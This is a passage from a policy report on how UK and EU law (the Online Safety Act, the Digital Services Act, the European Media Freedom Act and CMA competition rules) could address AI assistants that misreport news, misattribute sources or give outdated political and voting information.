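In a feed, prominence means a place near the top, but its meaning for an assistant is less clear. An assistant would have to draw on trusted providers first, or name them in its answers. That would have helped with the invented story about Moldova's parliamentary speaker. But Gemini took its joke about Elon Musk from Radio France, and Copilot's bird flu trial came from a BBC article nearly 20 years old. Any likely list of trusted providers would include both broadcasters, so a prominence rule could have made those two errors more likely. An assistant also needs information on whether a page is satire and when it was published, which a list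 of approved organisations doesn't provide. The German draft would require public-value providers to supply their items in machine-readable form. If that included each item's date and type, it might do more for accuracy than the quota.

The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation whose main provisions have applied since August 2025, lets news providers identify themselves to very large online platforms. A provider can declare that it is editorially independent, answers to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, and does not publish AI-generated material without human review. The platform must then normally give reasons, and a chance to reply, before it restricts that provider's content. If the platform doubts the declaration, it can ask the national regulator. This avoids an official list of news organisations, but it lets the platform decide first who counts as one.

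The Act's safeguards do not help a publisher whose work an AI search engine misreports. The European Parliament had proposed that the Act cover online search engines, but the final text leaves them out, as die medienanstalten (2026), the joint organisation of the German media authorities, points out. Even if the Act covered them, its safeguards concern the removal and restriction of content. Google can leave a BBC article fully available in its search results and still misreport it in the summary above them.

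The Act also set up the European Board for Media Services, which brings together the national media regulators. The Board can issue opinions and coordinate action but cannot fine anyone. According to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (July 2026), under the draft German treaty the state authorities should ask for the Board's opinion before acting against media services from outside the EU. It is doubtful that an American assistant would count as a media service, since the Act ties that term to editorial responsibility.

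The Board could be useful without any new powers over AI companies. Some broadcasters in the EBU study marked more strictly than others, and national regulators running their own tests would have the same problem. Through the Board, they could agree on one set of questions and one marking guide, have people from different countries mark some of the same answers, and publish error rates comparable across languages. A regulator in a small country could then show that an assistant did worse in the local language than in English, which it would struggle to prove alone.

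## What the UK Online Safety Act covers and leaves out

Besides regulating broadcasters, Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which sets rules for social media, search engines and pornography sites that have links with the UK. A company can fall under the Act without a licence or a British office. The Act already covers many of the AI assistants that people ask about the news, but it doesn't require their answers to be true.

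### Which assistants the Act covers

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these is outside the Act. The search criterion is the most important of the three for news.

ChatGPT with web search meets that test. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) classes a standalone tool that gives "live" results from the internet as a search service. Google's AI Overviews also meet the test, because the letter includes tools that modify or add to the results of an existing search engine. A chatbot that answers only from its training data does not meet it, even if millions of people ask it about politics. A newspaper's chatbot that searches only the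 paper's own archive does not meet it either, because *Part 12 Interpretation and final provisions* (2024) excludes services that search just one website or database from its definition of a search engine.

The test is harder to apply to single answers, because an assistant may search the web to answer one question but not the next. The Act defines search results as content presented "by operation of the search engine", a phrase discussed in Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*. When Gemini named Francis as the current pope and cited no page, a search engine probably played no part. Gemini would still be a regulated service, but that answer might fall outside the duties on search results. This gap would matter because answers from training data are the most likely to be out of date.

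Taylor Wessing, a law firm, also asks who is responsible when an assistant uses another company's search engine. The Act holds whoever controls the search engine's operations responsible, and those operations include generating responses to users' requests. An assistant's owner controls how it generates responses, so the owner would struggle to pass responsibility to the search company, though the Act's wording leaves room for argument.

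In a Commons debate in November 2025, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on whether the Act covers generative AI. In 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made by Grok, but could not use the Act to investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

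### What a covered service must do

A search company must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content and take proportionate measures to reduce it. These duties concern the company's processes, and a company that follows Ofcom's code of practice counts as having complied. If a company breaches its duties, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block the service. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from certain lawful material, such as content that promotes eating disorders.

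For adults, then, the Online Safety Act's protections depend almost entirely on whether content is illegal. Section 59 defines illegal content in terms of criminal offences. Some are "priority" offences, including terrorism and fraud, which companies must guard against without waiting for a report. Most other offences count only if the victim is an individual. The Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm.

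An AI assistant might tell a million people that a minister has resigned when she hasn't, or blame the wrong army for breaking a ceasefire. Neither statement is normally a crime, so the company has no duty under the Act to look for such errors or reduce them. The same is true of an honest mistake about polling day. Ofcom could receive thousands of complaints about these errors and have no power to act. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), notes that Ofcom also cannot resolve individual complaints under this regime. It uses them as evidence of how well a service protects its users.

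### The offences closest to false news

Section 179 of the Online Safety Act created an offence of sending false communications, in force since 31 January 2024. A person commits it by sending a message they know to be false, without a reasonable excuse, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to someone likely to see it. After the riots of summer 2024, a court jailed a man for three months for pretending on a TikTok livestream that rioters in Derby were chasing him. Taylor Wessing (2024) observes that the offence covers deliberate falsehood (disinformation) but not misinformation, and expects it to be hard to prove that even a human sender knew a message was false.

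The Act's false communications offence hardly fits a machine, because it requires knowledge that a message is false and an intention to cause harm. Taylor Wessing's analysis of generative AI leaves open whether a chatbot's output can satisfy the mental element of a crime. Section 192 of the Online Safety Act largely answers that question. When a company judges whether a bot's output is illegal, it must consider the state of mind of the person assumed to control the bot. Nobody at OpenAI knows what ChatGPT has just told a particular user, let alone intends to harm that user. If staff learned of a recurring falsehood and didn't correct it, they would have the knowledge but still not the intention. The Act also says that the provider of an internet service is not the sender of messages that pass through it. Parliament presumably had messages between users in mind, but an AI company would certainly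 cite the rule.

Foreign interference is a more promising basis for action, because it is a priority offence. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to act for a foreign power to interfere in British politics, among other things, by means such as misrepresentation. If the Pravda network invented a story about a British party leader to sway an election, the page could be illegal content, and an assistant that searches the web would have to reduce the risk of serving it. Whether the assistant's own paraphrase would be illegal is less clear, since the assistant's owner wasn't working for Russia. The invented quotation about Moldovans and sheep would probably not qualify, because the offence protects the UK's politics and interests. Nearly all the errors in the EBU study would also fall outside the offence, because no foreign state was behind them.

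### Duties that mention news or misinformation

The largest social media services, which the Act calls Category 1, must apply their own terms of service consistently. If a platform's terms ban false claims about voting, it must enforce the ban. But this duty concerns what users post, and Taylor Wessing reads the Act as excluding posts from accounts the platform controls. On that reading, X could ban its users from making false election claims but allow Grok's own account to make them, at least until a user shared one. The duty doesn't apply to search services.

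The protections for journalism have a similar limit. Under section 18 of the Online Safety Act, a Category 1 service must normally warn a recognised news publisher, and give it time to object, before removing or restricting its content or adding a warning label. In May 2026 the official text still marked this duty as not yet in force. Misquoting an article does not trigger the duty. For search services, the Act excludes content on news publishers' own websites and full copies of their articles, under *Part 3 Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*. An AI summary of a BBC article is neither, so the Act can cover the summary but not the article. That division is sensible for accuracy, but it achieves little while the duties cover only illegal content.

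The parts of the regime that deal most directly with misinformation carry no penalties. The Act required Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation, which publishes reports and advises on how services should deal with false information but cannot direct a company to do anything. Ofcom also has a separate duty to promote media literacy, which includes helping people judge whether online material is accurate. In June 2026 it made media literacy recommendations to companies, but it cannot enforce them.

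### How Parliament left lawful falsehoods out

Early plans for the Act were broader. The government's 2019 Online Harms White Paper listed disinformation among the problems companies should tackle. The UK Government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) contained "safety duties protecting adults", and an early print of the *Online Safety Bill* still had a clause on content harmful to adults. Kemi Badenoch, then running for the Conservative leadership, called this "legislating for hurt feelings", and opponents objected that restricting lawful speech would push companies to delete anything doubtful.

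In November 2022 the government dropped the adult safety duties, and a later print of the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* omits the clause. Ministers replaced the duties with the rule about terms of service and with tools that let adults filter content on the largest social platforms. The filters cover suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, abuse and hatred, but not falsehood.

Restoring the old clause would do little to improve news accuracy. The clause would have applied only to the largest social media services, and would mainly have required them to state in their terms of service how they treated harmful content. The provisional list of such content that ministers published in July 2022 included dangerous health claims that were demonstrably false, but not false claims about politics.

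### The 2026 power over AI services

The government can now extend the Online Safety Act to more chatbots without a new Act of Parliament. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 216A, which lets the secretary of state amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that content is only a small part of its output. The regulations could therefore cover a chatbot that never searches the web, and could allow Ofcom to investigate and fine its owner.

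Ministers had made no such regulations by 8 December 2026, when they opened a consultation that runs until 26 January 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is proposing a new category of AI services under Ofcom and wants views on how to close the gap, not whether to. The government plans to lay regulations in Parliament in 2027. A new taskforce on labelling AI content will separately consider how people can tell what they are seeing and what to trust, but it can only make recommendations.

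The power does not extend to news accuracy. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), it concerns illegal conduct and leaves out content that is dangerous but lawful. Ministers may rewrite almost any definition in the Online Safety Act, but section 216A expressly forbids them to amend the meaning of harm, so they could not use the power to add "misleading voters" to it.

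Ministers' power to amend any provision that mentions a bot could still affect false answers, because it covers the rule about whose state of mind counts. They have a good reason to review that rule, since a model has no intentions and its owner rarely intends a particular output. But if they removed the mental element from every offence, the false communications offence would require little more than a false statement. Courts might refuse to read the power so broadly. It would still be safer for the regulations to leave that offence unchanged, because Parliament shouldn't create a duty of accuracy as a side effect of rules about abuse images.

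### What an amendment would have to say

Parliament would need to pass a new Act to give Ofcom this job, and would first have to decide who the Act covers. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, cites a government estimate that 80% of the 25,000 British providers under the present Act have fewer than ten employees. A general duty of accuracy would fall on volunteer-run forums as well as on Google. The new duty should apply only to AI services that answer general questions for a large number of UK users, and should cover all their answers, whether or not the service searched the web first.

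The amendment could cover "news or information about current affairs", a phrase the Act already uses to define a news publisher, as well as information about how to vote. It could require the company to run proportionate systems designed to reduce the risk of answers that are materially false, out of date or credited to a source that did not make the statement. The word "materially" would limit the duty to significant errors, serving part of the purpose that "due" serves in broadcasting. The amendment would also need its own test of harm, because a wrong account of a trade war, for example, rarely causes physical or psychological harm.

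Ofcom would need power to test assistants itself, demand error rates by subject, and order companies to fix the causes of recurring faults. It should count unnecessary refusals as well as errors. The law should bar it from ruling that an answer to a contested political question is true or false, or dictating a replacement.

The practical argument for using this regime is that much of it already exists. Ofcom can demand information from search companies, which already follow its risk assessment rules, and the planned category of AI services would cover most of the other AI companies. The fines are large enough to matter to Google, and the existing duties concern companies' processes.

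Ofcom's record under the Act is less encouraging. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into the Act on 27 July 2026, and on 3 November it questioned four people who had helped to shape the law. According to the uncorrected transcript, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair began by citing Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the child safety duties took effect. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the 2019 white paper, thought the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work underlies the Act's duty of care, said that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions. If she is right, a broad duty to prevent harm from AI would do little for news accuracy unless Parliament specifically mentioned accuracy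 in the law.

Smith is more doubtful about the whole design, arguing that companies must be able to predict what the law requires and that users' freedom of expression is at stake whenever a company acts to satisfy Ofcom. Both points are strong objections to a vague accuracy duty. At present a company can at least compare content with the definition of a crime, however awkwardly. Such a duty would offer no comparable definition, so Ofcom would in practice decide, through its code, what counts as a material falsehood about politics. Ministers can set strategic priorities for Ofcom's online safety work and, in exceptional cases, direct it to change a draft code.

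Writing such a code would also take time. Smith quotes Ofcom telling the Lords that consultation, human rights law and the need for robust evidence limit how quickly it can move. The Act became law in October 2023, and Woodhouse does not expect it to be fully implemented until mid-2027. Parliament could shorten the process by starting with voting information and attribution, which Ofcom could check without a code on what is true about a war or a minister.

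## How the EU Digital Services Act treats an assistant as a search engine

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, can address false statements that are legal, but only on the largest services. The Act sets rules for companies that carry other people's content online, from web hosts to social networks. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must also assess and reduce the harm they may do to society, including to elections and public debate. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, applied these duties to a standalone AI assistant for the first time by designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services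 Act*.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. It had passed 120 million by October 2025. At that point the Commission aimed to decide in the first quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (Stieffatre, 2026), but it took until the end of August. The difficult question was whether a service that writes its own answers is a search engine at all. User numbers were already well above the threshold, so they can't explain the delay.

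Article 3(j) of the DSA, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject. The service must return results "in any format" in which information about the request can be found, so the results need not be a list of links.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) makes the fullest case that ChatGPT meets this definition. ChatGPT sends queries to other companies' search engines and returns a summary with links, and users can make it their browser's default search tool. Some publishers block it from their sites, but the words "in principle" in the definition allow for that, and even Google indexes only a fraction of the web. Google and Bing now put AI summaries above their links too. If writing a summary took a service outside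 the definition, Google could escape the DSA by dropping the links.

The main objection is that ChatGPT may not be an "intermediary". Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that an intermediary is supposed to be neutral towards content that other people produce. ChatGPT produces most of its content itself, which may be closer to editing than to searching. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* reported that Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three basic types of intermediary: services that transmit information, store it temporarily or host it for users. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT hosts users' prompts, which it must store to carry on a conversation.

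That reply is rather strained, because the prompts do not mislead people about elections. But the objection would also imply that Google has stopped running a search engine, since German media regulators treat its AI Overviews as Google's own content. Nobody draws that conclusion. The DSA also separates liability for content from the duty to assess risks, so OpenAI can be legally responsible for ChatGPT's text and still have a search engine's duties.

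The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT an online platform, the category for social media and marketplaces. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this might have suited OpenAI, because platform law protects companies from liability for what users upload. That protection might not have covered ChatGPT's answers, since the DSA offers it only for information that users provide. Lorente and Gardhouse wanted the Commission to apply both labels, because paying users can build their own versions of ChatGPT and publish them for others. OpenAI has not said how many people use these versions, so the Commission could not easily have shown that they had enough users to pass the threshold.

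OpenAI did not contest the description of ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* mentions that Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their designations. Both lost in the EU's General Court in 2025, but their cases concerned online shops and did not test how Article 3(j) applies to generated text.

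### When ChatGPT does not search

ChatGPT searched the web for about 46% of queries in 2025, according to a figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite, and answered the rest from its training data. The European Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it does both, but the announcement does not settle whether the new duties cover answers written without a search.

Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that the DSA should apply when, for example, a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. It may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for, although misinformation could easily come up in that conversation. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and what gaps would result if they are two.

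The Commission's past practice offers some support for a narrow reading. It designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for its private messaging, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note. They see a way around this in Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". The chat function could be one of those systems. The Commission's announcement describes its new powers to investigate in similar words.

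Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even without web access. Its training data includes much of the internet, and it answers the same sort of questions as a search engine, so they regard drawing on that data as comparable to consulting an index. This is the least convincing part of their case, because Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites and a model working offline doesn't perform any.

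The related-systems argument is better, though the Commission may not need it for factual questions. If ChatGPT named the wrong pope because it had not searched, the fault would lie in the part of the service that decides when to search, which is surely part of how a search engine functions. Any other reading would let OpenAI reduce its legal duties by having ChatGPT search less often, which would make its answers about current events worse. A long conversation about whom to vote for is a less clear case, because a search might not have improved it. But the same model writes both kinds of answer, and investigators could hardly examine it for one purpose while ignoring the other.

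### Assistants outside the strictest rules

In early September 2026, ChatGPT was still the only standalone assistant designated under the Act. Any assistant that searches the web could also be designated if it has enough users. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, advises companies in that position to start preparing.

Some assistants come under the rules because they are part of a larger service. Google Search and Bing have been VLOSEs since 2023, so Google and Microsoft must assess the AI answers that appear inside them. Grok is built into X, which the Commission has designated as a platform. A Commission source told Stieffatre that the Commission would have reached a different conclusion about ChatGPT if it had been part of a social network. So Google must assess the risks of an AI Overview that misreports a BBC article, but the DSA's strictest duties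 don't apply to the same mistake in the Gemini app unless the Commission designates the app too.

Whether a service meets the threshold also depends on figures that companies publish about themselves every six months. The DSA counts a search engine's users as people who submit a query and see "indexed" information in response. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, since any prompt might trigger a search. OpenAI counts only users of the search function. ChatGPT is above the threshold on either count, because its search function alone has 159 million users. But an assistant with 60 million users, of whom 40 million see search results, would be above the threshold only if all its users were counted.

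An EU-wide user threshold is a poor fit for national elections. If everyone in Denmark used the same Danish assistant, it would have about six million users and still fall below the threshold, however badly it misinformed them. Lowering the threshold would impose the strictest duties on small companies that could not afford them. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) quotes an estimate of €260 million a year for a single large platform. Lawmakers could instead give smaller assistants only the duties that concern voting information during a campaign.

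### How wrong answers become a systemic risk

Article 34 of the DSA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires the largest services to assess "systemic risks" arising from their design, functioning or use. It lists illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's wellbeing. The fundamental rights include freedom of information and the "freedom and pluralism of the media". A false answer can fall under several of these categories without being illegal. Under the DSA's preamble, companies should also pay particular attention to misleading content.

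Factual errors about politics fit best under civic discourse and elections. Lorente and Gardhouse add that an assistant gives one coherent answer where a search engine offers several sources, so users have less reason to compare accounts. Attribution fits partly under media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice and citation of sources affects publishers' visibility. Crediting a broadcaster without providing a link, as Gemini often did in the EBU study, would be relevant here even when the facts were right.

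The DSA does not define "systemic", but it requires companies to consider how severe and how probable a risk is, which rules out treating every mistake as a breach. If ChatGPT gives one voter the wrong closing time for a polling station, that person may miss the chance to vote, but the election is not at risk. Suppose one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users asks it one question about how to vote. Researchers who tested seven assistants in the United States found that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter. At that rate, ChatGPT would give about 94,000 such answers. The European rate could be quite different, but even a much lower one would affect thousands of people.

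However, the total number of errors matters less than their pattern. If 94,000 errors are scattered over 27 countries and favour different sides, they harm individuals but will rarely change an election result. A few thousand identical errors in one city could decide a close mayoral race. An investigator would therefore need to know whether the same error recurs, who sees it and what causes it. A fault in how ChatGPT reads election dates in Slovak could be a systemic risk in Slovakia while hardly affecting the EU-wide error rate.

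Article 34 covers foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, so OpenAI could not rule out a risk just by citing the British research on the 2024 election, which found little harm to voters on average. A company that has already seen its assistant give wrong voting dates should be able to foresee that the assistant may give more.

### The yearly cycle

OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by January 2027 and at least one a year after that. It must also complete one before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) points out that this may be more demanding for AI companies, because they update their models and features often. A new default model can change the error rate for every question, but OpenAI could argue that it is not a new feature because the text box looks the same.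 The Commission should make clear that a new default model requires a new assessment.

Under Article 35, OpenAI must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It can largely choose the measures itself. It could make ChatGPT search the web whenever someone asks who holds an office, send voters to the electoral authority's website, or stop generating answers about a disputed result on election night. The DSA doesn't set a maximum error rate, and a company that measured its errors badly might underestimate how much it needs to reduce them.

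Article 37 is supposed to guard against this by requiring a yearly independent audit of whether the company has met its obligations. The company chooses the auditor, as Olaizola Rosenblat notes, and pays for the work, although the DSA has rules to prevent conflicts of interest. The auditor may also lack the skill to judge accuracy. It can confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for testing answers about elections without knowing whether an answer about a Czech coalition dispute is correct. An audit of news accuracy would need journalists to mark a sample of answers in each language.

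Article 42 requires the company to publish the results of its risk assessment, its measures to reduce those risks and the audit, though it can remove confidential information. The first companies under these rules had to assess their risks by the end of August 2023, but the public did not see the results until November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear around April 2028, when ChatGPT would probably be running on different models. ChatGPT's supervisors, the Commission and Ireland's media regulator (Coimisiún na Meán), receive the assessment much earlier.

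OpenAI describes the problem, chooses the solution and hires the firm that checks both. This arrangement is common in financial regulation and makes some sense, because the company has data that outsiders lack. It works only if outsiders can test the company's account against other evidence.

### What the Commission has asked for on elections

The Commission asked about false AI answers before it designated any assistant. In March 2024 it sent formal questions to Google Search, Bing and six social platforms about the risks of generative AI, including "hallucinations", or false information that a model produces. In May it ordered Microsoft to hand over documents on Bing's AI features that the company had not supplied. A company that responds incompletely to such an order can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover. The questions show that the Commission already read "systemic risk" to include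 unintended errors, though they do not mean that a company has done anything wrong.

In April 2024 the European Commission published advice on elections, *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which is the closest thing in EU law to an accuracy standard for AI assistants. The guidelines recommend that AI answers about elections rely as far as possible on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities. Quotations and references should be accurate and not misrepresent the source, and answers should name their sources where possible. Companies should test their systems before release, including with outside experts, and set "appropriate performance metrics" for the factual accuracy of answers to electoral questions. They should keep monitoring the results and act on them.

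The advice on quotations and references addresses errors like Gemini's on the fentanyl tariffs and Perplexity's altered quotes. If an assistant made such errors about an election, the Commission could reasonably ask what its owner had measured and changed. The guidelines also recommend having staff who know each country's language and politics, which would help with errors that an English-language test can't find.

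The guidelines are not binding. A company may choose other measures if it can show that they work, and most of the advice on AI applies only where it is "technically feasible". Companies also choose their own metrics, and can usually find one on which they do well. A company could test whether its assistant gives the correct election date, which is easy to get right, and leave out questions about which parties might form a coalition. The Commission could prevent this by publishing a common set of test questions for each national election, with the electoral authority supplying the answers on procedure. The set should leave out questions about which party has the better policies.

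The guidelines apply mainly around elections. The Commission recommends that measures start one to six months before an electoral period and continue for at least a month afterwards. It says companies may also keep suitable measures at other times to protect public debate. A false report of a minister's resignation two years before an election could still count as harm to civic discourse under Article 34, but the Commission has given far less detailed advice on such cases.

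For measures against disinformation, the guidelines refer to the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement with technology companies that became a formal code of conduct under the DSA in 2025. According to the DSA's preamble in the text adopted by the Council of the European Union, following a code can count as a suitable way to reduce a risk, but it doesn't prove that a company has complied with the law. If a company refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission may hold that against it, so the code is only partly voluntary. The code also deals mainly with deliberate deception, such as fake accounts and advertising that funds false stories. It could help keep the Pravda network out of an assistant's sources, but it would do little to stop the assistant from misreading an honest source.

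### Complaints and outside researchers

Anyone in the EU, or an organisation that represents users, can complain about a breach of the DSA to their country's Digital Services Coordinator, the authority responsible for the law. In September 2025 a coalition of German media associations and campaign groups complained to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German coordinator, about Google's AI Overviews. A month later, Italy's newspaper publishers complained about the same feature to Agcom, the Italian communications regulator. Both complaints argued mainly that the summaries keep readers away from news sites and so endanger media diversity.

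Only the Commission can enforce the systemic risk duties, so a national coordinator passes on the complaint and any evidence it has gathered. This still helps, because local media notice errors in their own language that officials in Brussels would miss. But publishers have a commercial reason to complain about lost readers, and much less reason to report an assistant that gives the wrong date for a tax deadline. A regulator that relied on their complaints would receive many about attribution and traffic but few about ordinary factual mistakes.

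A person who received a wrong answer gets almost nothing from this procedure. The coordinator considers whether the company has broken its duties, and nobody orders OpenAI to correct an answer ChatGPT gave one user. The DSA lets users of online platforms challenge content decisions through an internal complaints system, but that right does not extend to search engines. It would be little use anyway, because it concerns decisions to remove or restrict what people post. Users can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, but a voter who missed an election because of a wrong answer would have to prove that OpenAI's systems were inadequate, that this caused the wrong answer, and that a lost vote is a loss that a court can compensate.

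Researchers may be more effective than complainants. Under Article 40(4), independent researchers can apply for internal data to study systemic risks and check whether a company's measures against them work. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and campaign group, is already using this route to investigate whether AI Overviews undermine media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. From January 2027, researchers will be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT. They could ask for data on how often it searches before answering political questions, or how OpenAI's own test results compare across languages, and use the data to check OpenAI's risk assessment.

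Access to public data under Article 40(12) is easier to obtain, because researchers don't need the same approval. It can provide millions of posts from a social network, but ChatGPT's answers are mostly private, so researchers would have much less to collect and would have to ask the questions themselves, as the broadcasters did. That method has become less reliable because ChatGPT can use earlier conversations to shape an answer, as Olaizola Rosenblat explains, so a test from a new account may not show what a regular user sees. To measure the difference, researchers would need internal data in a form that does not expose what people have asked about their health or politics.

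### Fines, and how long they take

If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand information, inspect premises and open formal proceedings. It sends the company preliminary findings, and the company has a right to reply and can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If these steps fail, the Commission can order changes and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

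The Commission took two years to reach its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. The fine was for misleading users with blue "verified" badges that anyone could buy, keeping an inadequate public record of advertising, and failing to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission decided first on these matters, which officials could verify without judging anyone's political statements, and left open its investigation into information manipulation on X.

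*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) lists two later fines, both for failing to curb illegal goods: €200 million against the online shop Temu in May 2026 and €550 million against AliExpress in July. These amounts are large enough for OpenAI to take seriously. But the Commission has yet to fine a company for failing to reduce lawful misinformation, so a case about ChatGPT's news answers would have no close precedent. The first case would most likely concern something simple, such as OpenAI never having measured the accuracy of its voting information at all.

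Investigations typically last 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog, so a case opened in January 2027 would end between July 2028 and January 2029. The decision could still be useful after OpenAI had replaced the model, because the DSA imposes a process duty, and a failure to test answers in smaller languages might well carry over from one model to the next. A company that cooperates can end a case much sooner. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a rewards scheme from the EU permanently, and the Commission closed the case 105 days after opening it. In urgent cases the Commission can order temporary measures, though an election might be over before the Commission had gathered enough evidence.

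A further difficulty is that the Commission, which supervises the largest services, also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade agreements. The DSA requires national coordinators, by contrast, to act independently and take no instructions from governments. Verfassungsblog calls the Commission's combination of roles a structural vulnerability because it exposes enforcement to outside political pressure. The Trump administration has threatened retaliation against countries whose digital rules affect American companies, as Hajdari reports, and it has banned the former commissioner Thierry Breton, among others, from entering the United States. If the Commission were slow to investigate OpenAI, outsiders could not easily tell whether the evidence was weak or the Commission was protecting a trade deal.

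Pressure could also come from the Commission itself, which has an interest in how ChatGPT answers questions about migration policy, farm subsidies and the record of the Commission's president. Even if the Commission never ruled on an answer, OpenAI might make ChatGPT more favourable to the EU on its own initiative. EU courts can overturn a fine, but they are unlikely to review a change that a company made to avoid one. The Commission could reduce this risk by leaving the testing of political answers to the national coordinators, and by publishing the questions and results before it decides whether to open a case.

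## How competition authorities reach attribution and accuracy

On 3 June 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' material clearly and accurately in its AI search answers. The CMA works mostly on mergers, cartels and consumer protection. It took up attribution because publishers said Google was using their articles in AI answers on terms they could not refuse, and it considered accuracy only as part of that dispute.

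### How Google came under the rules

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity, and its turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA can then write binding rules, called conduct requirements, for how the firm behaves in that activity, without first proving that the firm broke the law.

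The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, and the designation lasts until October 2030. Google handles about 90% of general search queries in the UK, according to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*. The designation covers AI Overviews and Google Search's conversational AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant.

The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), published in January, explained why publishers struggled to keep articles out of Google's AI answers without losing search traffic. Google collects web pages with a program called Googlebot and uses them for both ordinary search results and AI answers. A publisher could keep an article out of AI Overviews with a "nosnippet" tag, but the tag also removed the description under its link in the ordinary results. Google's research, from before it put AI answers in search, had found that showing less detail cut traffic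 to publishers by 45%. Few news sites could withstand such a loss, since data from 13 publishers showed that Google sent them 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined.

### The three parts of the publisher requirement

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers controls to withhold their pages from both grounding and training its AI models. For grounding in search, a publisher must be able to withhold a single page or a whole section of its site. Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary search results for opting out, or pay someone else to collect the withheld pages. It does not have to remove material that its models have already learned from.

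The second part is transparency. Google must explain how it uses publishers' content and what the controls do. It must also tell each publisher how often its material appeared in AI search answers and how often users clicked on it. Publishers will be able to identify visitors who came from an AI answer, so they can check whether those visitors stay longer or subscribe more often, as Google has suggested.

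The third part, on attribution, requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit material clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach it. Google may also consider users' experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources when it does so. It must explain publicly how it attributes material and how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI search answers.

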